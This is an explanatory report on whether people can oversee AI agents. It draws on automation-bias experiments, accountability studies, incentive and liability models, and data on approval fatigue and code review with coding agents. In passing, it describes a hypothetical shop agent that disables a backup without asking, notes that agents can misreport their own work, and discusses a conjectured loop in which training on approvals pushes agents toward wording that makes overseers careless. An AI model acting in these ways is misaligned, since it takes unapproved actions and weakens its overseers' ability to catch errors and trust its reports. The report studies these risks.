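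Neither the explanation nor the other instructions significantly changed omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's article on the experiment reports the same contrast. A likely reason is that a false directive gives people something on the screen to doubt, which reminds them of the warning, while a missing alert does not. In the shop, a course on automation bias might lead the administrator to question the request to delete 1,312 records, but would be less likely to make them look for the backup that the agent switched off without asking.

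Having a second person in the crew did not reduce either kind of error, even though both people were responsible for watching the instruments. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen did not reduce the errors either.

The results give limited support to the AI Act's clause on automation bias. They suggest that making people aware of the bias is worthwhile, but that just telling them to double-check won't make them much more aware. Lyell and colleagues also told their medical students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check. The students still withheld a safe medicine after 64 percent of the false alarms, compared with 7 percent when they had no alerts. Because every student received the same instruction, we cannot tell how much worse they would have done without it.

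Skitka's students flew straight after the training, so we do not know whether the benefit would have survived a week of ordinary work with an aid that was nearly always right. The published results on training also cover only the aid's failures, so they would not show whether the explanation made students distrust correct directives too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research up to 2010, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with Skitka's results if we take "prevented" literally, since even the best-informed students followed more than two in five of the false directives.

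### Practice with a system that fails

Pilots in a simulator have to deal with instrument failures, not just hear that they might happen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures adds anything to being warned about them.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life support system. In a four-hour session on the first day, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day they got an automated aid, which sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

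For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of ten faults during practice. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on what they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during practice. Both groups then worked with the aid for another 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and failed to announce the tenth.

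Eighty percent of the students who had only heard the warning missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures. The groups were small, and 18 percent was only two people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the students who had experienced failures had also been watching more closely before anything went wrong, calling up about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

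The difference had almost vanished by the second missing alarm, three faults later, when 22 percent of the students without the special practice missed the fault, compared with 18 percent of those with it. The students without it had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. Practice was useful because it let students experience their first failure where it did no damage. That would matter a great deal when overseeing an agent whose actions nobody can undo.

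On the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74 percent of the students followed its advice. Experience with missing alarms made no difference. Students with and without that experience had been checking about 60 percent of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnoses. The experience had made students warier about the alarm, but not about anything else the aid did.

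Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with the opposite kind of practice, in which the aid gave some students false diagnoses during training. These students later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur. But they did not watch the system more closely while the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people learned to distrust the particular function that had failed during training.

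This has some benefit, because an overseer who lost faith in the whole system after one missed alarm would waste time checking the parts that work. But it makes training more expensive. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways each can fail. Their aid had two main functions, raising alarms and diagnosing faults. An agent that can search a database, edit files, send emails and issue refunds has many more, and can combine them in ways nobody rehearsed. The shop could not stage every possible failure, so it would do best to begin with the costliest ones.

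Training someone to open the log does not guarantee that they will understand what they read there. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading that contradicted it. That was only about three people, but they resemble the administrator who sees both numbers and approves anyway.

Later experience may also weaken the effect of having seen an aid fail. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure. Bad experiences with the aid had stronger effects than good ones. This is encouraging for training that uses failures, but a laboratory experiment lasts hours, and an overseer may work with a reliable agent for months between failures.

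### What a decisive trial would compare

A better trial would randomise the training itself and have people oversee an agent. It could recruit database administrators who have not yet worked with agents and divide them into four groups:

| Group | Preparation before the test |
|---|---|
| Untrained | A course of the same length on an unrelated subject |
| Facts | Lessons on how agents work and what their limits are |
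| Warning | An explanation of automation bias, with examples of omission and commission errors |
| Practice | Sessions overseeing an agent that makes planted errors, with feedback on the ones they missed |

All four groups would learn to use the approval screen and read the log. No group is defined by domain skill, because that takes years to build and researchers cannot assign it at random. They could instead recruit both experienced administrators and beginners, then assign each person to one of the four groups. This would show whether a warning helps only people who already know what a bad deletion looks like.

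To resemble the job, the test should have each administrator spend a working day approving an agent's requests, nearly all of them harmless. The planted errors should include a wrong request, such as the 1,312 deletions, and a problem that the agent never raises, such as the disabled backup. Only some should resemble the errors in the practice sessions, because Bahner and colleagues found that practice did not transfer. A second group of administrators should judge the same records without an agent. If they miss an error as often as the overseers do, the cause is lack of skill, not automation bias.

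Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. The first planted error matters most, because people who have just caught one will watch more closely for the next, and each participant can meet a first error only once. Let *p*₁ be the share of untrained people who catch it and *p*₂ the share of trained people who do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

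7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. If training raised the catch rate from 50 to 65 percent, that would be about 170 people per group, or nearly 700 in all. Bahner and colleagues had about a dozen per group, enough to detect a very large effect but not a moderate one.

The researchers would also have to count the good requests that people rejected. Suppose again that ten of the shop's 1,000 deletions are harmful, and that an administrator catches five of those and wrongly stops 20 good ones. After a course, the administrator catches 6.5 harmful deletions on average but wrongly stops 60 good ones. If each wrongly stopped deletion costs €10, the 40 extra ones cost €400. If a harmful deletion costs €1,000, the extra catches save €1,500 and the course is worth having. If it costs €100, they save only €150, which leaves the shop €250 worse off even before it pays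 for the course.

Finally, the same people should take the test again after three months of ordinary work, and again after the provider has changed the model behind the agent. A course whose effect wears off within hours would satisfy most rules on training, but it would do little to help an administrator when the agent makes its first serious error months later.

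## Does holding a person responsible make that person check?

A person who knows how to check a system may still not do it. Many rules and company policies try to prevent this by holding that person responsible for the result. In experiments, this has worked under some conditions but not others. The experiments used decision aids or simple automated partners, and none tested whether people check an AI agent more carefully when they are held responsible for what it does.

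*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis by Wilkins (2019), distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain one's actions to someone. The shop's database administrator is responsible for approving deletions as soon as the task is in their job description. They become accountable when they expect the manager to ask why they approved a particular deletion.

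People tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it with co-workers, and Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, explain that the same can happen when they share it with an automated system. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between users and the harm they do, especially when users see the interface as a legitimate authority. For example, an administrator who reads "remove confirmed duplicates" may feel that somebody has already confirmed them.

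### Accountability in the flight simulator

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability, using the same simulated flight task as Skitka's report to NASA. According to a summary by Kupfer and colleagues, making participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias.

A student who has to account for accuracy has a reason to check the gauges. Accountability for something else could have no effect on checking, or could reduce it. If the shop's manager only asks the administrator how many requests they cleared that day, the easiest way to raise that number is to stop opening the log.

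Accountability did not help professional pilots in the same way. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation could mislead them. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which covered studies of students and commercial pilots, found that participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

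Feeling accountable may have caused people to check more, or careful people may both check more and feel more accountable. An employer could use the finding only if the feeling causes the checking, and would still have to produce a feeling that the experimenters' instructions apparently did not. Airline pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Instructions may do more to increase that feeling in students, or in office workers who have just been given an agent to supervise.

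Wilkins found few earlier studies of accountability with automation, and in those the researcher was present as an authority figure. Most overseers work without a manager beside them, so Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the separate scores of the player and the partner. Judging by the title of León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, the people who expected an interview shared more. Accountability changed how people behaved, but it did not significantly change the combined score or people's ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The game involved cooperation rather than catching errors,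 and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last.

The effect may also depend on who asks for the explanation. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found the greatest benefits when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to explain it, and did not know their audience's views. Employees, however, usually know what their boss thinks. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla propose the plausible hypothesis that managers may rely more on an algorithm when they expect the people holding them accountable to value its objectivity. If the shop's owner is proud of the new agent, the administrator's safest explanation for a decision may be that the agent recommended it.

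### Telling people that the law makes them responsible

Giving staff a notice about the law costs an employer much less than having a manager ask them questions. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a notice on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated every applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles from the overview.

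Everyone read a short description of the dashboard, and the 28 people in the control group read nothing more. Another 33 also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

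| Average per person | Control | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

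The warning about errors increased some kinds of checking, as the first two rows show. The notice about responsibility had no significant effect on any kind of checking, as measured by software that recorded participants' clicks. Yet people who read the notice agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible.

Neither instruction significantly improved people's choices. For the second job, people who had read the warning did their extra checking in transcripts of a chatbot's interviews with the applicants, which did not reveal the planted errors. They still rated their decisions significantly higher than the control group rated theirs. An employer relying on these ratings would have concluded that the warning improved the reviewers' decisions.

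This result is limited evidence because the task was easy, and average scores above four out of five left little room to improve. Groups of about 30 are also too small to reveal a modest effect. Across all the groups, people who visited more profile pages chose more of the right applicants, so checking was probably worthwhile, although people who are good at judging applicants may also read more about them.

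Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the responsibility notice failed. The first is that, in earlier research, people performed better when they had to answer for how they decided, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. This explanation fits poorly, because the notice told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning. The second is that people in any experiment expect to be evaluated, so the control group may have felt accountable already. If so, the notice might have more effect in an office where nobody looks at approvals. But it might instead have less effect there, because employees soon learn whether anyone asks them to explain their reasoning.

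### When correcting the machine makes more work

Some people who suspect an error let it pass because reporting it would mean extra work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. The workers reviewed carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers actually controlled the figures, so they could decide when the "AI" would be wrong.

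The researchers varied whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether workers who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether good performance earned a bonus. Workers who had to correct the errors they flagged corrected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The bonus had no consistent effect.

The bonus result weakens the case for paying people to be vigilant. The bonus gave people a personal stake in being right, which is much of what a penalty does. Beck and colleagues note that some earlier studies of performance pay in similar work found more engagement, while others found no effect. A larger reward, or the threat of losing a job, might still have worked.

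Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in an apparently unrelated survey, so the answers could not have been a reaction to the task. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, so they were not just rejecting everything. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing the right reviewer than by offering a bonus. But the researchers could not assign people their attitudes, and making an enthusiast sceptical might not give them a sceptic's habits.

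The effect of extra work applies more directly to the shop. If the administrator has to sort the duplicates by hand after rejecting the agent's request, approving it is easier, even after they have seen both numbers.

### How large an incentive would have to be

A simple model shows how the effort of checking and the threat of a penalty interact. Suppose a reviewer checks an output only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

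Here *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the error, and *L* is the reviewer's own loss if a wrong output passes. *c* is now the effort of checking; in the earlier calculation it was the catch rate. We can measure both *L* and *c* in minutes of the reviewer's time.

Suppose a check takes two minutes and reveals 60 percent of errors. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, *L*, the loss the reviewer expects from missing an error, has to exceed 2 / (0.01 × 0.6), or about 333 minutes (five and a half hours). If the provider reduces the error rate to 0.2 percent, *L* has to be five times as large to motivate the same check, about 1,667 minutes or three and a half working days.

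These figures assume that every missed error is traced to the reviewer. If the employer traces only one in ten, the penalty for each traced error must be ten times as large, or about seven working days' pay for the less reliable system and 35 for the more reliable one. Few employers would dock seven weeks' pay for one missed error, and few people would take the job if they did. Tracing more errors would let a smaller penalty have the same effect.

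The reviewer's loss from a missed error also differs from the organisation's. Suppose the administrator's time costs the shop €30 an hour, so that a two-minute check costs €1, and a harmful deletion costs €1,000. At an error rate of 1 percent, a check saves the shop €6 on average. At 0.2 percent it saves €1.20, still slightly more than it costs. But if the only consequence for the administrator is an uncomfortable hour with the manager, a check at the 1 percent rate saves them about 22 seconds on average but takes two minutes. The administrator therefore has reason to skip a check that would save the shop money.

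*L* was probably very small for the online workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, since they were unlikely ever to hear about the emissions figures again. Someone who has found an error gains from correcting it only if *L* is larger than the effort of correcting it. When *L* is close to zero, even a little extra work can make the correction not worthwhile.

The model treats checking as a calculation, but much of it is habit. A person whose mind has wandered has not decided that the check is not worth the effort. The failed bonus also suggests that raising *L* may not work as neatly as the formula predicts.

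More important, a motivated reviewer may still lack the skill to recognise an error, which the model represents as a low *d*. An administrator who cannot tell a true duplicate from two relatives at one address might find only 10 percent of the wrong deletions by checking. At an error rate of 1 percent, *L* would then have to exceed 2,000 minutes for checking to be worth their time, and they would still miss nine errors in ten. Being held responsible might persuade them to learn more about the database over a few months, but in the short term it is as likely to make them reject every request they do not understand.

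### Blame without control

A penalty severe enough to make people check a very reliable system will sometimes fall on somebody who could not have caught the error. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the blame for a failure falls on a person who had little control over the system. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

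Htin applies the idea to the fatal Uber crash of 2018 in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a 2026 commentary in the Digest of Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology. The test car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, was charged with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people become distracted, as the driver did, when a company asks them to watch a machine that rarely requires intervention.

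That argument seems only partly right. Attention does fade during passive monitoring, but this explains a wandering gaze better than it explains watching a video. The driver could have watched the road, so some of the blame was hers. Her share does not necessarily reduce Uber's, because Uber was responsible for a system that relied on one person's attention to make up for the software's failures.

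Htin's example of social workers who use predictive algorithms is a clearer case of blame without control. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. A social worker who cannot tell which cases the algorithm has got wrong risks blame either way, so a larger penalty does not make checking more useful to them. They may instead make whichever choice is easier to defend.

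Putting most of the blame on the overseer can also make the system less safe. A company that can blame a careless employee has less reason to fix the software, even though it is usually the only party that can.

### Placing duties on the companies

Htin would make companies more responsible through the law of negligence, under which people can claim compensation for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula to decide what care was reasonable. A party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution for which *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. The formula resembles the model of checking above, but here *L* is the harm to the victim, not the reviewer's own loss.

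Htin argues that the formula fails when the precaution is a human check. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see, then asks a doctor to verify its findings. The burden of verifying them is effectively infinite, so the doctor is not negligent, and the patient may be left without a remedy. Htin proposes defining the burden as a set of steps that companies can take and courts can verify.

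Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around what people can do, and train overseers on how the system fails as well as how it works. A hospital would be liable if it never let its doctors practise with a diagnostic tool that was producing fabricated output.

Under Htin's proposal, developers would have to show that people can oversee their product. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume that the developer had been negligent, unless the developer proved that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute. Htin argues that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer has to make a system easier to understand only once, but its customers would have to make up for an opaque one every day.

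Both would have to monitor the system after its release and report major failures and near misses to a central database. Developers would have to keep repairing flaws as they were discovered, much as a car manufacturer has to recall a faulty model. The database would help courts and insurers estimate *P*, which is now often little more than a guess.

The checking model gives some support to this division of labour. The administrator can decide only whether to check, while the companies can change how long a check takes and what share of errors it finds. If a better log cut the time per check from two minutes to 30 seconds and raised the share of errors found from 60 to 90 percent, the loss needed to motivate a check at an error rate of 1 percent would fall from 333 minutes to about 56. The shop could then get careful work from an ordinary employee without threatening a severe penalty.

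Some scholars would go further and hold developers strictly liable, meaning liable for harm whether or not they were careless. Htin objects that this would burden innovation, could stifle open-source development, and suits products that stay the same after sale better than AI systems that change. But under strict liability, unlike under Htin's proposal, a developer could not escape liability with paperwork. The proposal treats following a recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and Htin points to a Texas law that already protects developers on similar grounds. A developer could complete every step of a risk management process and still sell an agent whose log nobody can follow, and the proposal does not require companies to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

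Negligence law also depends on somebody noticing the harm and suing. Relatives of a person killed by a car will, but a customer whose record disappears from the shop's database may never find out. For that kind of error, the administrator's manager is probably the only person who can ask how the administrator decided to approve the deletion.

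## Does overseeing agents leave people able to oversee them?

Overseeing may erode the competence that courses and incentives can build. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their claim covers both attention, which can fade within an hour, and skill, which usually fades much more slowly. The best evidence on attention comes from people who use coding agents, while the evidence on skill comes mostly from decision aids and chatbots.

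### How the job could wear down the person doing it

Someone who uses an agent usually wants the task finished, but also has to judge each step the agent takes. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. Because most of its requests are harmless, the person gets used to approving them and pays less attention to each one, which is called approval fatigue. Over time, the person also does less of the underlying work, so they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the skills needed to recognise a mistake.

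Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to how companies train agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by whether users approve of the results. If a tired overseer approves a bad action and the developer counts the approval as a success, training makes the agent more likely to produce whatever led to the approval, which might be a confident summary or a simplified plan that is easy to skim. Such outputs make the next overseer less careful, which leads to more careless approvals.

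Suppose, for example, that one in 100 of the shop agent's deletion requests is harmful, and that the agent can word its requests in two ways. When a request lists the number of records and where that number came from, the administrator rejects 60 percent of the harmful ones. When it only says "remove confirmed duplicates", they reject 20 percent. If they approve every harmless request, they approve 99.4 percent of all requests with the detailed wording and 99.8 percent with the short one. Training the agent on approvals would therefore push it towards the short wording, even if the provider didn't want customers to be careless, and twice as many harmful deletions would get through.

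This training loop is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. They support the loop mainly by analogy with chatbots. People prefer and trust chatbots that validate them more often than another person would, so training on users' ratings can reward flattery. But Mitchell and colleagues do not describe a case in which careless approvals made an agent harder to oversee. The loop would also occur only if the developer treated approvals as proof of success without checking what happened later, such as whether the user had to restore the records.

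### How often people approve an agent's requests

There is much better evidence that people stop reading approval requests. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

As with the police officers who followed Viogén, a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. But the two rates are hard to compare, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different approach, while they usually have little reason to reject a command unless something is wrong with it.

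To measure vigilance directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

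The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still have been poor overseers if rest breaks had kept them at that level. Many may never have read the requests, or may have read them without recognising the danger.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have hurt them, and people guarding their own code might do better. Anthropic does not report randomizing how many requests came before the dangerous one, so testers who had seen 50 requests may have had different tasks or habits from those who had seen five. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

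Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval system switched off, which prevents approval fatigue but also means that users never see the requests that should worry them.

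### What changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share is above 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who have completed around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are no less watchful than newer ones.

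This is plausible, but some of the increase would occur even if users were no more watchful than before. Once someone has switched off approval requests, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent while it works. Users also sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In about a third of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

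People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the beginning. To find out whether experience makes users better overseers, researchers would need to know what share of the agent's errors users catch, and the usage data do not include this.

Intervening less can also be a sensible response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and it could not see everything the agents were connected to. Still, the figure suggests that an overseer may be right to ignore most actions,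 provided they notice the few irreversible ones.

### A day with 240 requests

Even an overseer who never got tired could run out of time. Suppose the shop's agent makes 240 requests a day, and checking one properly takes three minutes because the administrator has to open the log, compare the counts and look at some of the records. Checking them all would take 12 hours, but an eight-hour day with no breaks or other duties allows at most two minutes for each request.

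The administrator could check 160 requests properly and approve the other 80 unread, or check all 240 in a hurry. The better choice depends on whether they can tell in advance which requests matter. If 80 of the requests only read data, skipping those may do very little harm. If the administrator has to guess which to skip, about a third of the harmful requests will be approved unread.

If one request in 500 is harmful, the administrator will meet one about every two working days, and roughly six days in ten will contain none. If they catch 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they will catch one about every 15 working days. Unless somebody traces the harmful requests they miss back to the agent, the agent will seem to them to go wrong about once every three weeks, when it actually goes wrong about every two days.

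The agent therefore looks about seven times as reliable as it is, and it looks most reliable to the overseers who miss the most errors. This could contribute to the learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues describe, even if providers don't change how they train agents.

### What happened to review when output doubled

A company that adopts coding agents can increase its reviewers' workload faster than it adds reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it.

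The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
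| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them, so AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase, but reviewers had to handle all of it whatever the cause.

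The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was approved without comment or got no human review at all. This looks more like a limit on time than a loss of ability. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures do not measure how much of the code people read.

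The most obvious signs of poor quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The automated reviews may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the earlier human reviews may have caught less than the company believed. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed and code that works but will be hard to change. The findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, according to He and colleagues, but they do not rule out a slow one.

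This was one company, and it paid for AI tools without setting limits on their use. Open-source projects show a more uneven pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and finds that people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", which seems to mean people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. These contributors therefore already got less review than others before agents were common.

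### The shortcuts of experienced developers

Interviews give a better idea of what people do when they can't read everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of whom used coding agents every day. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they had developed four shortcuts for it:

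- They read the agent's plan and assumed it had done what the plan described.
- They ran tests and took a pass to mean that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when it worked with a programming language or library they did not know.

Each of these saves time by replacing a hard check with an easier one, and each has a typical way of failing. A test can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Relying on the plan is risky because an agent can misreport its own work.

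Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar domain is the most worrying of the four, because that is where the overseer has the least domain skill. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had carefully reviewed every line and said "they looked legit", but he had little basis for judging what he read.

Developers also found it harder to understand code they had not written. One described their understanding of it as "very surface level" and had spent quite some time working out how to change a font size. If the agent corrected a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had altered something else.

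The interviews also contain evidence that people do not simply give up control. The developers put considerable effort into oversight before the agent started, barring it from certain actions, working out a plan with it, and splitting large tasks into pieces small enough to check. One still read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could review, rather than laziness.

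These are self-reports, and nobody measured how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, and an overseer learns less about those from a quick look at the result.

### Whether the skill itself fades

Skill decay, the loss of ability through lack of practice, is harder to reverse than fatigue or overload, which ease with rest or a lighter workload. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt with operators of industrial plants, describes both skill decay and the difficulty of checking a computer in real time.

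An operator who mostly monitors a machine still has to take over when it fails. But people keep the skills to do this only through practice, and the machine now does the work that used to provide that practice. The failures the operator must handle also tend to be unusual and to require more skill than the ordinary job did. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training.

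She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. They could rely on that experience, but their successors would never have it. The same may happen with agents. An administrator who spent ten years merging customer records by hand has a good sense of what a false duplicate looks like. Someone hired next year only to approve the agent's deletions may never develop that sense.

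The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, applies this reasoning to professional work in general. It asks when a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts but no longer writes any would stop noticing a strategic omission. It also claims, without data, that in many cases today's overseers could no longer do the job without AI.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a survey of 21 experienced users of agents, 12 of whom named the erosion of their own understanding of the code as a leading worry. Exposure is also high, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These findings don't show that anyone has lost a skill.

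#### Doctors who had got used to AI

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after.

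Before the centres had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. After the centres introduced it, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the drop.

The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so some of the decline may reflect workload. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched less actively because they had got used to the system pointing them out. That change of habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI.

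The study measured how well doctors found adenomas without the AI, not how well they supervised it. The two are related, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably find fewer of those the AI misses. But the doctors used the AI as a decision aid and still carried out every examination themselves, whereas the administrator who approves deletions no longer does the underlying task and so could lose more skill.

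#### Reliance and later errors

Nicolas Spatola's research relates more closely to oversight because it examines what happens when a system people rely on gives a wrong answer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the research for policymakers. When assistance was designed for immediate efficiency, particularly by giving direct answers, people relied on it more over time. That reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors when the assistance later gave incorrect guidance.

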